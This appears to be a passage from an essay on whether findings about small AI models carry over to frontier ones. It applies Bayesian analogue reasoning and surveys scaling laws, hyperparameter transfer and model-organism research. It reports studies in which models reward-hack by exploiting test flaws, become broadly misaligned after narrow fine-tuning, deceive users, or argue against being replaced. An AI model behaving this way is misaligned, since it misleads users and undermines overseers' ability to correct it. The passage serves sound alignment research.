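They accept that the first two problems may disappear if we consider the amount of confirmation, because most of these effects would be negligible. The choice between the drugs may only show that people trust one estimate of 80 per cent more than the other. It is also not obviously wrong for a good indirect test to outweigh a poor direct one.

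For readers who still find the problems serious, the paper, whose subtitle is *Bayes Meets Jeffrey*, proposes a procedure with two steps. Let D be direct evidence from the target, such as the recovery of human patients. Researchers first use the result from the rats to update the probability of D. They then use D, which is still uncertain, to update the hypothesis about humans. Jeffrey conditionalisation, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is a rule for learning from uncertain evidence. If P*(D) is the updated probability of D, the new probability of M is

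P(M|D) × P*(D) + P(M|¬D) × P*(¬D).

Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter prove that this is higher than P(M) if D is more probable when M is true than when it is false and the conditions of Theorem 1 hold. They also prove that the increase is never larger than the ordinary Delta, and never larger than the increase from observing D itself. The first two results follow from writing the increase as

Δ × [P(D|M) − P(D|¬M)] × [P(M|D) − P(M|¬D)],

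since both brackets are positive and neither can exceed 1.

Let D be the detection of Hawking radiation from the black hole by some future instrument. D has a probability of 0.9 if M is true and 0.2 if M is false. The success with the fluid raises the probability of D from 0.61 to 0.68. The second step raises the probability of M from 0.58 to 0.634, an increase of 0.054 instead of 0.108.

The smaller number depends on the quality of an instrument that nobody has built, which should not affect what physicists can learn from a fluid today. If that future instrument were poor, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the increase from the same fluid experiment would be only 0.004. This happens because the result from the fluid makes D more probable only by making M more probable. The second step then works back from D to M and loses information. Jeffrey's rule is meant for cases where the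 new information bears on M only through D, which is not the case here.

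## Reasons to expect small and large neural networks to behave alike or differently

AI researchers can measure their target system much more freely than physicists can measure a black hole. A neural network consists of layers of simple units connected by adjustable numbers called parameters. The source system might be a language model with 50 million parameters, and the target a frontier model, one of the most capable available, with perhaps a trillion. Both use the same kinds of units and learn from similar text, so they are much closer than a fluid and a black hole to being of the same material type, as Evans and colleagues use the term.

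As with mice and humans, though, similar material does not guarantee that a result will carry over. In place of a universality argument, researchers need a reason to think that a particular property does not depend on a network's size, or depends on it in a known way. Most of the four main candidates concern how training proceeds or a network's internal structure, and little of the evidence concerns what the trained model does.

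### Training settings that carry over

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, and after each batch of text the training program moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how large these moves are. Training is slow if the rate is too low and breaks down if it is too high. Settings that people choose in advance, such as the learning rate, are called hyperparameters. Trying hundreds of values on a frontier model would cost too much, so developers would like to find the best values on a small model and reuse them on the large one.

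With the usual settings, the best learning rate for a small network can be wrong for a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained simple networks to recognise images and found that the best learning rate shifted about tenfold as the width, the number of units in a layer, grew from 256 to 8,192. They explained how to correct for this using the central limit theorem. If we add up n independent random numbers with a mean of zero and multiply the total by c, the typical size of the result grows without limit or shrinks towards zero as n grows, unless c shrinks as 1/√n. If we set c = α/√n, the distribution of the result approaches a fixed bell curve, and the best value of α for a given purpose settles too. If α = 2 works best with 100 numbers, where c = 0.2, we can keep the same α with 10,000 numbers, where c = 0.02. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, does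 something similar for a network by adjusting the learning rates and starting values of each type of layer according to width, so that every layer learns at a similar pace in narrow and wide networks.

Of the four candidates, this one is most like the renormalisation group. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) treats a real network as an approximation to an infinitely large one. Two networks close enough to the same limit should behave alike and have the same best settings. But different scaling rules lead to different limits, and in some of them the network stops learning new internal features. The analogy with the renormalisation group is imperfect because engineers choose a network's limit, while a fluid's symmetries determine its fixed point.

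The method has a good record. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings for one with 6.7 billion, which did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), others have since studied the method in models with up to 10 billion parameters. However, Yang and colleagues list some settings that do not carry over, including dropout and weight decay, which are used to prevent overfitting. They also warn that the method may not be enough for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset.

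The mathematical proofs cover much less. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges to a fixed value above zero as width grows. The proof applies to networks that compute only linear functions and learn by plain gradient descent, and language models meet neither condition. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that convergence alone does not account for the large savings developers see in practice, and conjectures that the savings come from some simpler structure in the training process.

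For language models, the derivation of μP assumes that the number of training steps and the amount of data stay fixed as width grows, and that the updates to a layer line up fully with the layer's inputs. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that none of these assumptions holds in practice. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested the assumption about updates and inputs in models with up to about a billion parameters and found that it held only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step, kept wide and narrow networks learning at the same pace.

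Kalra and Barkeshli gave a different explanation. μP differs from the usual rules in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations in models of up to about a billion parameters. Nearly all the benefit came from a higher learning rate for the embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers. With this change, some versions of the usual rules transferred reliably even without weight decay. They ran each configuration only once, on a single dataset, so their results may not settle the disagreement.

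Transfer is therefore a well-supported trend, but its original explanation does not fit real language models. Researchers could check the explanation's assumption about updates and inputs, unlike Unruh and Schützhold's assumptions about black holes. They found it false in these models, although transfer still worked. This result is reassuring for the sizes already tested but less so for a model a hundred times larger, because developers who do not know why a method works cannot tell when it will stop working.

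Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, compared what networks of different widths compute, not just their settings. On an easy image task, sufficiently wide networks had nearly the same loss throughout training, gave nearly the same answers on individual images and had similar internal structure. Language models of different widths agreed early in training, but the narrower ones later fell behind, and averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not close the gap. Wider networks stayed close to the infinite-width limit for longer, so a small model is a better guide to how a large one behaves early in training than at the end.

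### Scaling laws and collapsing curves

A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. A common form is

L = L₀ + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and researchers fit the other numbers to their results. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. If a is 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters has half as large a second term. The law is an observed trend, and there is no guarantee that it continues beyond the data.

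Many researchers had concluded that small models do not follow scaling laws reliably. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the models were badly tuned. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they saw no law. With 64 combinations it appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. In the Bayesian network, bad tuning is like turbulence in the fluid, because it can disrupt the source system even if the shared assumption is true.

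The fitted laws were less useful for long extrapolations. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs each, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values of L₀, which dominates the prediction for huge models. They also compared two placements of the layers that keep a network's internal numbers in a normal range. Which design was predicted to do better in very large models depended on whether both had the same L₀, which the small models could not test. One design stayed ahead if they did, but if each could have its own L₀, the other appeared to overtake it eventually, at sizes beyond those tested.

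Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained language-model-style networks with about 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and small images. They subtracted L₀ from each network's loss, divided the difference by its final value, and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves for different sizes fell on top of one another. When the learning rate decreased towards the end of training, the curves for different sizes differed less, for much of training, than the losses of separate runs at a single size. Physicists see the same kind of collapse when they rescale measurements near a critical point.

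If the scaling law holds, we can derive this collapse. In suitable units the loss above L₀ is D⁻ᵇ + N⁻ᵃ. For a fixed amount of computation, which is proportional to N times D, the loss is lowest when

bD⁻ᵇ = aN⁻ᵃ.

At the end of training the data term is then always r = a/b times the size term. At a fraction x of training the data term is larger by a factor of x⁻ᵇ, so the rescaled loss is

(rx⁻ᵇ + 1) / (r + 1).

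N no longer appears, so the curve is the same for every model size. The derivation is valid, but it assumes the scaling law, so the collapse onto one curve is not an independent reason to expect the law to hold for larger models.

The collapse also depends on how developers train the models. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), from the chip company Cerebras, reports collapse in a family of practical language models, but only when the hyperparameters were optimal for the amount of data. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models, whose ratio of training data to parameters varies, do not collapse. Two models with the same basic design may therefore not belong to the same family in this sense, and a researcher who wants a small model to stand in for a large one may have to match the training recipe too.

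### Small models of large failures

Training sometimes fails in large models with settings that were safe in small ones. Many language and image models contain attention layers, which score how much each word or image patch should draw on every other. In an image model with 22 billion parameters, these scores grew so large that training failed. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, produced the same failure in small models by raising the learning rate. Rescaling the quantities that go into the scores, which had prevented the failure in the large model, also prevented it in the small ones.

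They then used the small models to predict when a larger one would fail. Every run in which the largest score passed 10,000 had failed. By extending the trend across sizes, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass this value at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it failed as predicted, with a largest score close to the one they had calculated. They had observed the threshold rather than derived it, but they had some evidence that large scores caused the failures. When they forced the scores up in a model with 10 million parameters, its loss worsened at scores of around 1,000, and at 10,000 it predicted worse than a model with no attention layers.

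The successful prediction supports using small models for one type of failure, but other types may scale differently. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random words into the training text of models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and repeated each experiment 20 times. None failed on clean text, but many failed on noisy text. They confirmed that the threshold for failures due to high learning rates was the same at every model size, though in their experiments it was about 4,000. Failures due to noise began at about 1,800.

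Noise also did more harm to larger models, especially those with more layers. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15 per cent of runs when only 5 per cent of the text was noise. Testing noisy data only on small, shallow models would have underestimated the risk to large ones. Both problems make the loss climb suddenly, so researchers had to look inside the network to tell them apart.

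### Similar representations

When a network processes an input, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, called a representation. Two networks represent things similarly if, for example, both give similar lists to "dog" and "wolf" and different ones to "dog" and "invoice". The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that more capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. If true, this would be a reason to expect a small model and a large one to share internal structure.

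*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the evidence came from how researchers measured similarity. Many common similarity scores rise with network width even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the inputs of one network, which destroys any real correspondence, and recalculating the scores.

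After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still tended to agree on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on how close they are. However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that Gröger and colleagues' correction for picking the best match can itself remove the trend, and that overall convergence remains an open question.

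Some experiments connect representations with behaviour more directly by using steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's representations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted a simple mathematical map from the representations of a small language model to those of a larger one, and used it to transfer steering vectors. Their results suggest that a vector found in the small model can steer the large one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, also transferred steering vectors successfully, but found that features related to meaning transferred differently from features related to structure. Both methods need access to the large model's representations to fit the map. They show that the large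 model can be steered towards the same behaviour as the small one, which is weaker than showing that it behaves that way without steering.

Claims that two models contain "the same feature" also need care. Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a representation into parts people can interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained such autoencoders several times on one model, changing only the random starting values. In one example, with 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were the same each time. If the extracted features vary this much for a single model, differences between the features extracted from two models may be weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

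### What changes with size

Even when the loss falls smoothly, performance on particular tasks often does not improve smoothly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39 per cent). In the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to classify. Realistic changes to the data or the experimental set-up could also change a task's pattern.

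Some sudden jumps have a simple explanation. Suppose a task requires ten steps in a row, and a model has the same chance of getting each one right.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column can improve gradually with size while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. Someone who tested only models in the first row would conclude that they cannot do the task and would have no warning of what larger models could do. Measuring single steps would help, but Lourie and colleagues note that better measures remove only some of the irregularities.

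Training methods can also lose their advantage as networks grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters. The best alternatives were faster than the standard one, AdamW, but their speedup shrank with network size, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the optimisers Signum and Lion could beat AdamW in small models with enough text in each batch, but not in larger ones. Even a benefit that carries over can shrink. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that separate hyperparameters for each type of component made training 2.3 times as efficient in a model with 50 million parameters, but only 1.32 times as efficient in their large run, so small-model results can correctly predict the direction of an effect but not its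 size.

### From loss to deception

The best link between loss and what models can do is a result Lourie and colleagues take from earlier work. Models that learn from the same data and reach the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. Lourie and colleagues found that this held on a few simple tasks, but they warn that it breaks down when the data change.

This link concerns a model's abilities, but people who worry about deception mostly want to know how the model will use them. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions or complete tasks. They could take two copies of one pretrained model and reward one for honest answers and the other for answers that users merely find convincing. One copy may then deceive users much more often than the other. No scaling law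 for pretraining loss can predict this difference, because that loss is the same for both copies. Researchers who deliberately build misaligned models rely on being able to change a model's behaviour in this way after pretraining.

Even within pretraining, rare situations hardly affect the loss, because it is an average over an enormous amount of text. The loss on a single word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. Suppose one word in a million comes at a point where a speaker could either lie or tell the truth, and in the training text the speaker tells the truth. A model that assigns the truthful word a probability of 99 per cent has a loss of 0.01 on that word, and a model that assigns it 1 per cent has a loss of 4.61. Averaged over the million words, the difference is 0.0000046. If the average loss is about 2, both models fall on practically the same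 scaling curve, even though they make opposite predictions about whether the speaker will tell the truth.

A low loss can also require a model to predict lies well, since people lie in novels, court records and online arguments. Larger models may therefore become better at producing deceptive text as their loss falls. But whether such a model deceives its own users depends on the situation and its later training, so we cannot predict this from the loss alone.

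Even if all the regularities in this section continued up to the largest frontier models, that might not make a small model's rate of deception any more likely to match a large one's. In the Bayesian network, if X is the shared assumption that a scaling law holds and M is the claim about deception, P(M|X) would then equal P(M|¬X), and Delta would be zero. To get a positive gap between these probabilities, researchers would need to measure deception itself in models of several sizes with the same later training, or find what causes deception in small models and show that the same cause is present in large ones.

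## What studies of AI model organisms show about other models

Researchers who want to measure misbehaviour in models of several sizes often have to make models that misbehave. An AI model organism is a model trained or prompted to show an unwanted property so that researchers can study it. The name comes from biology, where mice stand in for people. Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed a research programme around such models in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), and in 2024 a larger team that included Hubinger trained models whose bad behaviour persisted after safety training. Since 2025 researchers have also begun to test how far results from one organism hold for other models.

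### Worst-case, natural and constructed organisms

Francis Rhys Ward's 2026 taxonomy divides organisms by purpose:

- Worst-case organisms make a problem as hard as possible, in order to test a safety technique. For example, one team gives a model a secret quirk and another team tries to find it.
- Natural organisms show which failures can follow from realistic training. Researchers make a plausible change to the training process and observe what happens.
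- Constructed organisms have the property because researchers put it there directly, by whatever training works. The purpose is to learn how a model with that property behaves.

Daniel Tan and colleagues accept this division in Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026.

A single natural organism is enough to show that a certain kind of training can produce a behaviour, but not how often it does so or in which models. A constructed organism doesn't even show that the behaviour can arise by itself. If researchers train a model to value its own survival and it then argues against being replaced, they learn how such a model might act, but not whether ordinary training would ever produce one. Worst-case organisms support the inference that a technique which works on the hardest case will also work on easier ones, but only if researchers have some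 reason to think the organism is a harder case than the models they worry about.

Biologists can compare a mouse with a human, but Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) point out in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that alignment researchers often have nothing to compare a model organism with, because the dangerous models it stands for do not exist yet. The paper suggests having the organism acquire its behaviour in roughly the way a future model might, since the two may then represent that behaviour internally in roughly the same way. This hope is reasonable, and researchers can partly test it now by checking whether results carry over between existing models.

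### Emergent misalignment in small and large models

The most studied natural organism began as a production model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned in 2025 on examples of code with security holes. When asked about things unrelated to programming, the model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. This is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples causes broad misbehaviour. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

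Turner and colleagues (2025) then produced emergent misalignment in smaller models, across three model families and with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Their training sets included bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. These small organisms are useful for understanding GPT-4o or its successors only if the same thing happens in small and large models.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both copies complete 240 neutral sentence openings on subjects such as power, violence and deception. Another AI model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The difference between the two copies' scores measures the effect of the insecure code, apart from any damage from fine-tuning itself.

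Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and a Qwen3 model (235 billion) showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in only one run. Across all 13 models, the effect correlated with size (r = 0.67), and they suggest a threshold at around 200 billion parameters.

The evidence for a threshold is weak. Two of the 13 models have 671 billion parameters, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. The effect was 3.74 points in DeepSeek-V3.1 but 1.82 in the equally large version without its later training. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters moved by about 1.5 points on average, more than the 1.1 of the Qwen model with 235 billion, although the Llama result was statistically significant in only one run. Training length also matters. The models that became misaligned did so late, after learning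 93 per cent of the coding task on average. If models of different sizes reach that stage at different times, comparing them after the same amount of training partly measures how far each has progressed.

The training data mattered even more. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the code with reckless medical advice, all 12 of the models they trained became significantly misaligned, including the small ones. This may explain much of the apparent conflict with Turner and colleagues' results, which also came from training on bad advice. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that reckless advice to patients is close to their test questions about harm and safety, so a small model may do badly on those questions without having generalised far from its training.

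Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, addressed this problem by removing test questions on the same subject as the training data. They trained eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so a rise from 20 to 60 per cent gives a shift of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, had an average shift of 0.217, so small models can generalise beyond the subject they were trained on. But Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The largest shift, 0.565, was in a model with 14 billion parameters, and the two smallest shifts were in models with 27 and 31 billion.

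Some of these differences may have other causes. The model with the largest shift also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The 27-billion-parameter model barely changed, perhaps because its unusual design prevented the fine-tuning method from modifying parts of the network. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset and tested no models above the supposed threshold.

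Comparing models from the same family removes some of the other differences between them. The first row of the table reports a result by James Chua and colleagues that Schreiber and Goldstein cite.

| Models | Training data | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 and 32 billion | Bad medical advice | 0–9% misaligned | About 42% misaligned |
| Qwen3, 8 and 32 billion | Average of 13 datasets | Shift of 0.236 | Shift of 0.197 |
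| Gemma 3, 4 and 12 billion | Average of 13 datasets | Shift of 0.217 | Shift of 0.220 |

The larger Qwen3 model is far more misaligned than the smaller one in the first row and slightly less misaligned in the second. The rows use different measures, so their numbers are not comparable. But if size alone determined how susceptible a model is, the two models should rank in the same order on both measures.

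Another way of producing misalignment gave a steadier trend with model size. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained Qwen3 models on their own output, with the word "Excellent" as a fixed cue, and measured how readily they complied with harmful requests. The change in compliance was more positive at every step in size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Compliance fell in the smallest model, so an experiment on that model alone would have wrongly suggested that the training makes larger models less compliant too. Small models were more compliant to begin with, which left less room for an increase. Larger models are also better at using extra information in a prompt, which this kind of training relies on.

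Two models that misbehave equally often may misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues also asked their 104 trained models the original eight questions about emergent misalignment. Among pairs of models with identical scores on these questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 in at least one of the eight kinds of misbehaviour, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the original questions on average, although their rate of discriminatory answers had shifted by 0.18, so a researcher who used only those questions could conclude that the training had no effect.

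The explanation of an effect may be harder to reproduce than the effect itself. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition inside the network as it became misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice. The model became misaligned, but the internal signs of a transition did not consistently accompany the change in behaviour. A little training on good advice also seemed to reverse the misalignment and make the model resistant to a second round of bad advice. This result depended on the good answers being much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

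GPT-4o was a production model, so experiments on it directly tested the claim that narrow training can misalign such a model. But it is no longer among the most capable models, and none of these studies tested the frontier models of 2026.

### Repeating a production result with open models

Another natural model organism comes from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to reward hack in the company's own training environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Outsiders did not have the models or the details of the training, so Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models to find out whether the result held more generally.

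Four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, were trained on programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. In one version, the instructions described the flaws but prohibited exploiting them. In another, the model first read about 70,000 artificial documents about such exploits and then received no hints. Control models received the same training with the flaws removed.

In the version with instructions, all four models learned to reward-hack under most settings. In the version with artificial documents, only the two Olmo models did. Misalignment was much less consistent than reward hacking. The table shows the results for the Olmo models in the version with documents, with two training runs each.

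| Model | Average misalignment over six tests | Blaming a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% |

The two runs of each model differed only in their random starting point, so the gap between 65 and 39 per cent shows that a single run is weak evidence. The smaller model misbehaved more often, the opposite of the trend Schreiber and Goldstein found. But its control had also drifted towards misalignment, and the increase over the control was clearer in the larger model. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, became less misaligned than before.

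Anthropic's tests had worked well on Claude, but they counted smaller models' gibberish and misunderstandings as misalignment. Golechha and colleagues therefore also had to adopt a stricter scoring standard that required clear bad intent. Without it, some of the agreement between small and large models would have been false.

The mixed results suggest that open models of this size are not yet a reliable substitute for Claude on this question. The small experiments alone would have given little reason to expect a strong effect in production. However, the results do not refute Anthropic's finding, because the models, the data and the training environments all changed at once.

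Model families also differ in how far reward hacking itself generalises. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models on some kinds of exploit and tested them on others. Training made Qwen models use the unfamiliar exploits more often only when the researchers explicitly asked them to hack. It made GPT-OSS models do so whether or not anyone asked. A result from one family would have been a poor guide to the other, even with similar training.

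### How the training method changes an organism

Researchers often use model organisms to test interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal activity to try to work out what it has learned. Finding a quirk planted in a small model is supposed to be evidence that a method could find a real problem in a frontier model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tests whether such results depend on how the quirk was planted.

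They built 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. The quirks were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used three basic training methods, each with and without unrelated data mixed in:

- example conversations that show the quirk;
- documents that describe or contain it;
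- pairs of answers in which the better answer shows it.

In a seventh method, they worked the quirk into the preference data from the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise by accident. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

The organisms still differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret. One method used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. On average, it identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained organisms, but only 10.8 per cent of the time when the quirk was part of the original training data. The average was 16.3 per cent for 96 further models, which Szablewski and colleagues made by training clean models on the organisms' answers.

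The ranking of training methods often changed from one quirk to another, and sometimes between the two base models. Researchers had expected that mixing in unrelated data would make quirks harder to find. It clearly did in two of eight comparisons, but it made them easier to find in two others. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, although Szablewski and colleagues could check this for only one quirk. So most of the variation seems to come from researchers' choices rather than chance.

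As with the flume experiment, getting the expected result does not establish what produced it, since models that behave alike can differ a good deal internally. This matters most for worst-case organisms. A quirk that researchers add through brief, narrow training may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. If so, success with the organism is weak evidence of success in the harder case. Szablewski and colleagues did not check their conclusion on frontier models, and they note that models with a billion parameters are probably too small for sophisticated misbehaviour. But their results are a good reason to doubt optimistic claims based on only one way of making organisms.

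Tan and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment raise a related worry, that the training damages organisms in ways unrelated to the property under study. They tested models with artificial personalities, models with emergent misalignment, and models from AuditBench, a collection of organisms with planted quirks. Almost all had less consistent preferences than the models they came from, and many followed instructions less well. Some repeated their training material out of context. In 18,584 responses from one group of AuditBench models, 15.2 per cent mentioned a fictional AI system or its fictional maker from the training documents. In a sample of 300 of these responses, 41 per cent had no connection to the question.

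Several readers thought "fried" was too strong a word. A member of the AuditBench team replied that they had deliberately trained these models without step-by-step reasoning, which probably explained some of the damage, and that their main results came from other models. Another reader pointed out that a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well. These replies weaken the general criticism, but they don't account for the leaked training material. An auditor can easily find a quirk that the model keeps mentioning, and nobody should expect a frontier model to do the same.

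### Lessons that carry over between kinds of training

A general lesson about training may transfer to other models more successfully than a rate of misbehaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tests three such lessons about supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

One claim from Anthropic's work on Claude is that a behaviour generalises better if the training examples also give the reason for it. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to box its final answers to maths questions, then tested it on other subjects.

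| Training examples | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| Boxed answers with a neutral sentence | 62.5% |
| Boxed answers with the reason | 94.5% |

The lesson held in the small model, but a sentence unrelated to boxes also produced a large part of the improvement, and de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain why. So the small model may have reproduced the result from Claude partly for a different reason.

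The second lesson, which came from work on organisms, is that training a model on text written by another model can damage its abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy found this damage in models with 4 billion parameters, and then in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that other researchers had trained for alignment. Mixing in the model's own answers prevented most of the damage without removing the trained behaviour. In this case a lesson from organisms improved real alignment training, though in a model far smaller than a frontier model.

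The third lesson, also from organisms, was that later harmless training can erase a trained behaviour. In the same alignment setting, ordinary fine-tuning at one point removed 88 per cent of the improvement, but at most 39 per cent when the model had first been trained on documents about its principles. Each figure comes from a single run. The organisms of 2024 kept their bad behaviour through safety training, so researchers cannot assume either that a trained behaviour will last or that it will disappear. De la Fuente and Conmy concede that none of their three results was especially surprising, but they think confirmation in several settings is a reason to rely on a lesson.

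Most model organisms are made from a finished model, but a frontier model might pick up bad habits much earlier in training. To study this possibility, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They varied the training text about AI, then had the models choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AI, which made up about 1 per cent of the text, raised this to 51 per cent, roughly what random choice would give. Adding documents about well-behaved AI instead lowered it to 9 per cent.

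The rise occurred only on subjects that the added documents covered. On other subjects, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did no worse than the ordinary one. The documents about good behaviour still reduced bad choices on those subjects from 40 to 6 per cent.

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. The benefit of training on text about well-behaved AI largely survived. But the model trained on text about misbehaving AI now chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct in later training. They checked this at only one model size. But production models also go through later training, so anyone who measured the effect of text about misbehaving AI before that stage would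 have predicted the wrong direction for the finished model.

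## The network applied to frontier AI

The effect of a training text can reverse at a later stage of training, so a result from one model may not hold for another. It may still be some evidence about the other model, and the network built for black holes can help us work out how much. Dardashti and colleagues called looking for other scientific cases a natural next step for their model. There seems to be no published application to frontier AI, so the version below is only an illustration and uses invented numbers.

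The nearest published treatment is probably *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a conference talk on inferring a language model's abilities from its performance. It argues that good performance is weaker evidence of how a language model solves a task than of how a person does. Psychologists have studied human problem-solving for decades and know how attention or memory can interfere, but nobody has comparable knowledge of language models. This inference concerns one system at a time, so extending it from a small model to a frontier model requires a variable that the two share.

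### Whether training would produce a behaviour

Suppose a developer plans to reward a frontier model for passing automated tests, and worries that this would teach it to deceive users. Researchers first give a small model the same training. If B is the behaviour, the variables are:

- M: this training would produce B in the frontier model.
- X: this training produces B through something the two models share, so the differences between them do not matter.
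- A: this training produces B in the small model.
- E: tests on the small model find B.

The arrows are the same as before, from X to M and from X through A to E.

| Probability | Value | Why it is not 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) | 0.5 | Some effects of training carry over between models and others do not |
| P(M given X) | 0.8 | Later training could remove B from the frontier model |
| P(M given ¬X) | 0.3 | The frontier model could acquire B in its own way |
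| P(E given X) | 0.8 | The tests could miss B |
| P(E given ¬X) | 0.5 | The small model could acquire B for reasons peculiar to it |

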